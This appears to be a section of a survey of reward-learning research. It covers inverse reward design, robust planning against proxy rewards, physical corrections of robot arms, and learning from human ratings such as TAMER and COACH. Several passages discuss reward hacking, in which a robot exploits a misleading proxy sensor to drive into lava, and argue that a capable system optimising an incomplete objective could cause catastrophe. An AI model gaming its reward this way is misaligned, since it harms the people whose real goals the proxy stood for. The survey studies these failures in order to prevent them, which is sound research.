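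| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Its average scores match those under Alice's original proxy, which gave lava a weight of 0, because averaging a weighted sum over many possible weights gives the same answer as using the average weights. The inference therefore doesn't change its choice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a planner has near-certain reward estimates for every square except one. When it plans with the average reward, it values crossing the uncertain square at 8.0 and going round at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for risk, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round.

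Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible weights $\{w_i\}$ from the robot's belief and choose the path with the best worst-case score. They tested two versions:

$$\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\xi\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\ w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The first version looks for the weights that are worst for the path as a whole, while the second looks for the worst weights separately at each step, which makes it more cautious. The second was also substantially more reliable, which the researchers suspect is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Suppose a map has four uncertain kinds of terrain, each independently bad in half the samples. All four will be bad in only one sample in 16, so the first version could easily miss that case. The second can use a different sample for each kind of terrain, so it needs only one in which that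 kind is bad.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the robot's choice can depend on where the designer happens to put zero. Suppose one route crosses three squares of unknown terrain and another crosses one, and each square is worth either −1 or +2. The worst cases are −3 and −1, so the robot picks the second route. Now suppose the designer subtracts three from each route's count of squares. The first route scores 0 whatever the terrain is worth. The second has a count of −2, so it scores +2 if each square is worth −1, and −4 if each is worth +2. Its worst case is now −4, so the robot picks the first route. The robot's choice has changed even though the difference between the routes' scores is the same as before under either terrain value.

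One remedy is to fix the score of the starting position at zero, which inclines the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Another is to compare each path with the average features of the behaviour in training, so that the robot falls back on what is familiar. The researchers also tried comparing each path with all other available paths. In an initial comparison, the training average worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

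### The Lavaland experiment

The researchers tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using their method entered lava, as a share of runs, with how often a robot that took the proxy literally did.

In the easier tests, the robot had features that identified the terrain. The test for side effects included a lava feature that was always zero in training. The test for reward hacking used two sensors that agreed in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took its proxy reward literally would drive to the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor and the lava was nearer than the target. A robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that relying on the other sensor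 would have worked just as well in training, so it went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. The method reduced entries into lava in both tests.

The harder tests had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted it directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known kinds of terrain, the results were about as good as in the easier tests. The robot treated lava as risky because some weights that made no difference in training affected the reward for lava.

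The literal robot and inverse reward design both did worse when the researchers first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then based the reward on those labels. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square on a map as the target, which made the literal robot do worse. Inverse reward design did worse because it now had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that would explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

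No human designer took part. The researchers picked the proxy rewards at random in the easier tests and fixed them in advance in the harder ones. The experiment shows that the method can keep a robot out of unfamiliar terrain, but it does not test whether its model of the designer matches how people write reward functions.

### Robotics and AI safety as sources

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that using human behaviour as evidence about reward was "far from new". Their examples include shared autonomy, for which they cite Javdani and colleagues' work on hindsight optimization, and inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations. For learning from preferences, they cite a robot manipulation study by Ashesh Jain and others that used coactive learning. Their own contribution was to see that writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour, and that it needs its own model of how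 people do it.

Inverse reward design shares a principle with shared autonomy but doesn't use Javdani and colleagues' algorithm. Its model of the robot comes from Ziebart and colleagues, and its formal definition of reward design from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. It tries to prevent failures described in the AI safety literature. Robotics contributed a way of thinking about evidence to a project that was already about alignment.

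Hadfield-Menell worked in both human-robot interaction and AI alignment. In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), he thanks Dragan for her insight into "practical, algorithmic, human-robot interaction". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, interviewed him when he was a doctoral student and introduced him as a value alignment researcher whose recent work was mainly on algorithms for human-robot interaction.

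### Better evidence from designers

The researchers point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, for example, there might be no weighted sum that matched what Alice wanted. The error model is simple too, and doesn't allow for a designer's systematic mistakes. The robot must also solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex environments.

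Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same model to make the designer's job easier. Engineers often find that fixing a reward function for one environment breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and then multiply the evidence together:

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

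Here $\theta$ stands for the true reward's parameters and $\tilde\theta_i$ for those the designer wrote for environment $\tilde M_i$. The written rewards can contradict one another, because each is evidence only of good behaviour in its own environment.

In these studies, people did design the rewards, by moving sliders. Thirty worked on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less *regret* in new environments, where regret is the reward the robot loses by not taking the best possible path.

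The grid study also gives some evidence for inverse reward design itself. When the researchers applied the inference to the single rewards people had written for all the environments, those rewards did better in new environments, though not as well as the rewards written separately.

Follow-up studies on grids found smaller average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Designing a reward separately for each environment helped most when each contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds the task was easy either way, and with all five, designing for one environment was about as hard as designing for all of them. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot should take, whereas a real designer would first have to decide what good behaviour looks like.

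*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) took up the idea of asking the designer questions. In its example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one in training. Her reward function shows which flight is best in training but not how she would rank the others. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

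Comparing poor options can reveal much more than naming the best one. Asking which of five reward functions is best has only five possible answers, but there are 120 ways to rank all five. The system asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen ones, asking about small sets of options led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The simulated people in these tests made exactly the kind of errors the system assumed, so real designers might need more questions.

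This method can't solve the lava problem either. If two reward functions differ only in their weight on lava, they lead to the same path on a map without lava, so Alice has no reason to prefer one. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing training environments that contain the missing features, but that requires anticipating lava. Both follow-up methods reduce the robot's uncertainty, but they plan with the average of its belief, so the robot isn't cautious about the uncertainty that remains.

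### Newer results on proxy rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case when optimising a proxy, but they don't model the designer. They start from a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Dragan (2025), in which a proxy has a correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that an existing *reference policy* visits, but can differ from it by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

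Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation. They prove that a new policy $\pi$ improves on the reference policy by at least

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}$$

$R$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy changes which situations the system visits. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the true reward rises by at least 0.13. If the policy changes its behaviour more to get the same gain, and $\chi^2$ is 13, the bound is −1.6 and the policy could be much worse than the old one.

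The bound covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits, because the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad anywhere else. This rule would exclude both the lava and the pot of gold. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which penalises a policy for straying from the reference policy. Someone still has to supply the value of $r$, which is hard to know when the true reward is hidden.

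Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives general conditions under which a very capable system that optimises any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences eventually causes her an arbitrarily large loss. The loss arises because what the description omits depends on the same limited resources as what it includes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe proxy would have to contain. By a *consequentialist* objective they mean one that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Their starting point is that an incompetent system is usually harmless. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls just falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a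 threshold $V^\dagger$, which is no higher than the value of acting with no information at all. They prove that a proxy $\hat r$ that keeps a fully capable system above the threshold must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward $r^*$. The number $\epsilon$ is small when optimising an arbitrary reward leads to almost worthless outcomes. The number $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probabilities are.

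If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the formula requires about 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is infeasible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figures are far more extreme. For a system that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices proved impossible.

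The argument depends heavily on how far a system can generalise from the value of one outcome to the value of another. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes that the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help enough. Lavaland is at the opposite extreme from the basic theorem, because a few weights determine the value of every possible path. Human preferences lie in between, and the argument is much weaker if they are closer to Lavaland.

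Worst-case planning doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Once a robot has drawn its samples, the lowest score among them is a fixed function of the path, so a robot that maximises this score is still optimising a fixed objective.

Marklund and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the system optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition and for any limit on information, some proxy does better than acting with no information if the system optimises it gently enough. But limiting optimisation also limits what the system can achieve. The second remedy is to keep updating the objective while the system works, by letting it ask questions and letting the designer react to what it does.

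## Learning from physical corrections

A person standing beside a robot arm can correct its mistakes by pushing it. Suppose the arm is carrying a woman's coffee mug from a cabinet to the table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. She pushes the arm down.

Engineers have traditionally treated such a push as a *disturbance*. The robot can resist it, stop moving, or go limp and let her move the arm freely. In the most common approach, *impedance control*, the arm gives way when she pushes, as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. These responses protect her from injury, but the robot resumes its original plan once she lets go, so she has to hold the arm down for the rest of the trip to keep the mug low.

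*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that when a person pushes a robot, the push gives information about what the robot's reward function should be. The robot's plan is the best one according to its current reward function, so if the person has good reason to change the plan, the reward function is wrong in some way. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach and tested it further.

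### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues model the problem as a POMDP. The robot observes the positions and speeds of its joints, but not the weights $\theta$ the person gives to the features of the task. Her pushes are evidence about $\theta$. The reward is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for her effort, because she would rather not push. The robot assumes she is noisily rational.

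POMDP solvers are far too slow for an arm that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so the researchers simplified the problem. They used QMDP, as Javdani and colleagues had for shared autonomy, to separate learning from acting. The robot also keeps its best estimate of $\theta$ instead of a full belief, and plans one complete trajectory instead of an action for every state.

It then converts each push into the whole trajectory that the person seems to want:

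$$\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned trajectory. $U_H$ contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force moves the path. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the change smoothly to neighbouring points and leaves both ends in place. Suppose the plan has five points, at heights of 10, 60, 60, 60 and 10 cm above the table, and she pushes the middle one down by 40 cm. With the kind of matrix in the 2021 paper, the points on either side move down by 20 cm, so the heights become 10, 40, 20, 40 and 10 cm.

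To find the probability of $\xi_H$, the robot would have to compare it with every other trajectory she might have wanted. Laplace's method, which Dragan and Srinivasa had used for legible motion, replaces that comparison with one against the current plan:

$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\approx\exp\left(\theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)]-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a trajectory. The last term, for her effort, doesn't depend on $\theta$ and so has no effect on the estimate. Before any push, the robot's belief about $\theta$ is a bell curve with variance $\alpha$, centred on its initial weights $\hat\theta^0$. Taking logarithms and adding up the evidence from all the pushes so far, the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

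$$\theta\cdot\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\left[\Phi(\xi_H^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_R^\tau)\right]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta^0\rVert^2$$

The first term on its own would favour infinitely large weights, and the second keeps them near their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a very simple update:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H^t)-\Phi(\xi_R^t)\right]$$

A feature's weight goes up if the corrected trajectory has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less.

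In the mug example, let one feature be height, in units of 10 cm, and let the other be how upright the mug is, from 0 to 1 at each point. The plan has totals of (20, 5) and the corrected trajectory has totals of (12, 5). The robot starts with weights of (0, 1), so it values an upright mug and is indifferent to height. With $\alpha=0.1$, the update is

$$(0,1)+0.1\times[(12,5)-(20,5)]=(-0.8,\,1)$$

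Both trajectories scored 5 under the old weights. Under the new weights, the plan scores −11 and the corrected trajectory scores −4.6. The robot replans with the new weights, so it keeps the mug low after she lets go. It will also keep the mug low over a second table, which it would not do if it had only memorised the corrected path.

To gain this speed, the robot gives up representing its uncertainty about the weights, which inverse reward design retains. Losey and colleagues found that the fast method did only slightly worse in a simple simulation with two possible values of $\theta$. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, its normalised regret was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a version that kept the full belief over $\theta$. But a test with two possible values is weak evidence about tasks with many unknown weights.

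### Coactive learning

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had already used this update, with a step size of 1, in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. They adapted it from an existing algorithm called the preference perceptron. In their approach, *coactive learning*, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person responds with a slightly better one, either by clicking on it in a ranked list or by moving one point of the path by hand while the arm's motors cancel out its weight. The person never has to demonstrate the best trajectory, which is hard to do with a seven-joint arm.

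A mathematical guarantee shows how good her corrections have to be. Suppose that each correction closes, on average, a fraction $a$ of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory. If the proposal is worth 4 to her, the best is worth 10 and $a$ is 0.5, her correction should be worth about 7. After $T$ rounds, the robot's average regret is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{aT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

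where $e_t$ is the amount by which her correction in round $t$ falls short of that standard. If there is no shortfall, four times as many rounds halve the bound. Someone whose corrections close a tenth of the gap instead of half needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Occasional mistakes average out, but a constant shortfall leaves a level of regret that the bound can't rule out however long she continues.

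The 2013 paper covered 16 grocery checkout tasks for the two-armed robot Baxter, such as moving eggs, or moving a knife with a person nearby. The longer journal version, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), added 35 household tasks for another two-armed robot, the PR2. The features included pairs of object properties, such as "liquid" and "electronic". A robot that had learned to keep a glass of water away from a laptop could therefore apply the lesson to other liquids and electronic devices.

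Experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The algorithms never received these ratings, which served only to evaluate them. The scores below compare the rating of each method's top choice with the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, so 1 is perfect:

| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
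| Follow hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Treat each correction as the best possible trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method used the same kind of feedback as coactive learning but did much worse. It treated each correction as ideal, so it accumulated examples that contradicted one another. Coactive learning treated a correction only as an improvement on what the robot had done, and this accounted for most of the difference in performance.

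Five people not involved in the research then trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks. On average, each task took them 5.5 minutes, during which they ranked trajectories three times and moved the arm twice. Jain and colleagues suggest that preferences varied slightly between users, because people's ratings of trajectories from the robot they had trained differed by 0.6 points on average from their ratings of trajectories from the robots others had trained. The evidence is weak, since two of the five preferred the trajectories that other people had taught.

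Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their update matches coactive learning if the person changes only one point of the path. But they derived it from a model of why people push robots, and their robot changes its motion while it is still holding the mug, whereas in coactive learning the robot improves on its next attempt.

### Ten people and a robot arm

In the first user study that Losey and colleagues report, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley corrected a seven-jointed JACO2 arm as it carried a cup. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used that robot before. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another and moved over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with impedance control and twice with the learning method.

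People used significantly less force on the learning robot and spent less time in contact with it, and its movements were closer to the intended ones (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, versus 1.7 for impedance control, and its collaboration at 4.8 versus 1.8. They didn't find it significantly more predictable. One person said that if you pushed hard enough, the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

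These are large differences, but the tasks suited the method. The robot already had the right feature for each task and had to learn only one weight. The researchers also chose the objective and showed people the desired path, so they could measure success without knowing anyone's real preferences. The baseline, impedance control, can't learn, so the comparison shows that learning from pushes helps, but not that this update is the best way to do it.

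### Pushes that change too much

Pushing a seven-jointed arm so that only one feature of its motion changes is hard. Suppose the person in the mug example also tilts the mug while pressing it down, so that the totals go from (20, 5) to (12, 3). The ordinary update gives weights of (−0.8, 0.8). The robot now gives less weight to keeping the mug upright, which she didn't intend, and she may have to push again to correct it.

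Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan's remedy, first published in 2018, is to assume that each push has one purpose. The robot updates only the feature that changed most, which here gives (−0.8, 1). She can still correct the tilt with a separate push. The rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If the designer measured height in metres, total height would fall by 0.8 while uprightness fell by 2, and the robot would conclude that she wanted to tilt the mug. The researchers therefore scaled all the features to be equally sensitive.

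In simulations with a person who tended to pull the arm towards herself by accident, the robot needed corrections at an average of 3.56 time steps when it updated one feature at a time, and 5.24 when it updated them all. A study of twelve people with the JACO2 arm gave a more complicated result across two tasks, one where only the weight on height was wrong and one where the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too.

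When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced significantly more accurate final weights. When only height was wrong, this method preserved the correct weight on the cup's angle, but the robot learned the right height significantly less well. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported having less to undo. How long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly, and the robot's actual path did not improve overall. The researchers had told participants how each version interpreted corrections, which may have influenced the ratings.

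Both versions can learn only about features the robot already represents. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies corrections that none of the robot's possible objectives explains.

### When one push makes sense only with the next

The methods so far also treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so her first push squeezes or stretches the bag, and her second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will infer that she doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

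Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes under each candidate set of weights:

$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\rho^{K-t}R(\xi_H^t,\theta)-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{K}\lVert a_H^t\rVert^2$$

The first sum adds up the reward of the trajectory after each push, and $\rho$ controls how much the earlier trajectories count. The second sum penalizes effort, where $a_H^t$ is the force of push $t$. The robot compares this score with the highest score that anyone with those weights could have achieved in $K$ pushes. Even someone determined to protect the bag couldn't have avoided squeezing it a little, so the squeeze is only weak evidence that she doesn't care. Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow, but the robot can do it in advance for each candidate set of weights.

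Nine people corrected two real arms, five times each, and the robot had to identify the right preference from three candidates:

| What the robot learns from | Correct preference identified |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final trajectory | 53% |
| The whole sequence | 82% |

Interpreting the pushes separately was no better than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. In a browser-based task with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence with one robot, but much less informative with two. Using the whole sequence therefore seems to help in tasks where people can't fix everything at once. Choosing among three candidates is also easier than learning weights from scratch, which the earlier methods do.

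### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many pushes the robot considers together. Suppose a laptop and a cup stand side by side, and a person drags the arm 30 cm away from both because she is worried about the laptop. The robot can't tell which object she was worried about. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because both distances have changed by the same amount.

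*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that she move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Dragging the arm changes its distances from the laptop and the cup by 30 cm each, and might also lengthen its path. Moving the laptop changes only the arm's distance from the laptop, again by 30 cm, so only the laptop can explain the correction. But such an edit doesn't show how fast the arm should move or what posture it should take, so people would still need to correct the arm for those.

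Their system, FERRET, learns a new feature, such as "too close to the laptop", rather than a weight on an existing one. It trains a neural network on examples that run from bad situations to good ones. In one version, the network receives each object's position relative to the robot's gripper. Moving the laptop 30 cm to the left then gives the network the same input as moving the gripper 30 cm to the right, so it can learn from either.

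Ngui and colleagues tested three situations, with five training runs for each amount of data. When the laptop and the cup were side by side, arm movements did not teach any version that only the laptop mattered. With edits that moved the laptop away, the version that used relative positions learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two versions that worked out the relations between objects marked too wide an area. An earlier method, which FERRET extends, failed to connect the feature with the laptop. In the last test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, and the two versions that had marked too wide an area did better. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, in virtual scenes. It is still unknown whether other people would think of moving the laptop, or would find it easier than pushing the arm.

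### Links to alignment research

Alignment research shares the general idea behind this work, that a person's intervention is evidence about what she wants. The evidence that it took up the update rule itself is much weaker. Most of the citations that connect the two run from robotics to alignment:

| Robotics work | What it cites from alignment or reward-learning research |
|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as the most general form of their problem |
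| Li and colleagues | "Reward-rational (implicit) choice", a 2020 framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan for learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour |

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey cite the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others on learning from human preferences as an example of a method that needs reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory.

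"Inverse Reward Design" cites Jain's work, so alignment researchers knew of coactive learning, but the citation does not show that their method depended on it.

Work on physical corrections overlaps with AI alignment more in its researchers than in its algorithms. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research centre at Berkeley, announced the 2017 paper on physical corrections in *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017) and described Dragan as one of its co-principal investigators. It publicised the work on updating one feature at a time in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Lecture10 human feedback*, list corrections beside comparisons, proxy rewards and the off switch as kinds of human feedback. An alignment paper that builds directly on the update may exist, but these sources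 show only that the two fields share some researchers and a way of interpreting what people do.

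## From human ratings and comparisons to the training of language models

A person who corrects a robot arm by pushing it has to know roughly where the arm should go. Rating what a machine has just done takes less skill, since someone who can't fly a helicopter can still see that one is flying badly. Knox and Stone (2008) built a learning method on this idea and called it *TAMER*, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". An *agent* is any robot or program that chooses actions.

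### Training by ratings

In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent has no other reward function. It fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating for action $a$ in state $s$, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris, a game in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears lines by filling them. The model was a weighted sum of the changes that a move makes to features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. After a rating $h$, each weight changes by

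$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\,\left(h-\hat H\right)\,\Delta f_i$$

where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in feature $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a move adds two holes and changes nothing else, the model predicts a rating of 0, and the trainer gives −1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight on holes falls by 0.2, so the model now predicts −0.4 for a similar move. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because she may be looking away or may already be satisfied.

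Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards far into the future, but a TAMER agent considers only the next rating. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects of each move. A good Tetris player, for example, would give a low rating to a move that leaves a covered hole, even though the harm comes many moves later. Because she rates the move itself, the agent doesn't have to work out which past moves caused a later success or failure.

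An agent that learns from a person's ratings has to allow for that person's reaction time. Trainers had more than a second per move in Tetris, but in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) therefore divided each rating among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. They assumed the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. With steps of exactly 150 milliseconds, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

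Nine people trained Tetris agents, four of them without a background in computer science. Knox and Stone compared the average result with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
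| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trained agents quickly became competent but never expert. Most trainers stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't improve further. The trainers had also practised on two earlier agents, so the figure of three games understates the human effort. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better over the first five attempts than a standard learning algorithm tuned for 20 attempts, and about as well afterwards.

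### Ratings that depend on the learner

TAMER treats a rating as a judgement of an action in a given situation, regardless of what the agent usually does there. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they used a learning rule that could keep adjusting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether the agent's past behaviour changes the ratings people give.

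They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had in fact programmed all of the dog's behaviour in advance. On its third attempt, every dog took a safe but roundabout route. On the first two attempts, some dogs had crossed the green squares, some had taken the same roundabout route, and some had taken the best route. People rated the first step of the third attempt on a scale from −50 to 50:

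| The dog's first two attempts | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings are closer to the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

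$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. If three routes are worth 10, 6 and 2, the middle one has an advantage of about 4 while the dog nearly always takes the worst route, but −4 once the dog has learned the best one. The advantage of the best route falls from about 8 to 0 as the dog adopts it, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

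Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the ratings. It uses each rating $f$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

A positive rating makes the rated action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

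One of the researchers used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. In another test, the trainer gave the TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward it drove forward, because TAMER had treated that reward as a new, lower score for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

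The robot comparison is weak evidence because the trainer was a co-author who used the training strategies COACH was designed for. The dog experiment is a better reason to doubt TAMER's assumption.

### Learning from the screen

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, kept TAMER's assumption but replaced its weighted sum with a neural network so that the agent could learn from images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where several strong reinforcement learning algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

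A network with tens of thousands of parameters would normally need far more ratings than a person can give. Before any human training, Warnell and colleagues therefore taught the first part of the network to compress two successive screens, 51,200 numbers in total, into 100 numbers. The ratings then only had to train the small remaining part. The agent also stored its ratings and reused them, updating its model every 10 time steps even though a new rating arrived only about once every 25.

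Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes, and by the end they had surpassed a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. The original TAMER, tested by five people on the same screens, learned nothing useful. Deep TAMER was tested on only one game with four possible actions, but the results showed that people can teach a skill they don't have, as long as they can recognise good play.

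### Asking people to compare

People use rating scales inconsistently. A passenger may not know whether a lane change deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 for safety, but she can probably say which of two lane changes was safer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns from such comparisons and chooses which ones to ask about.

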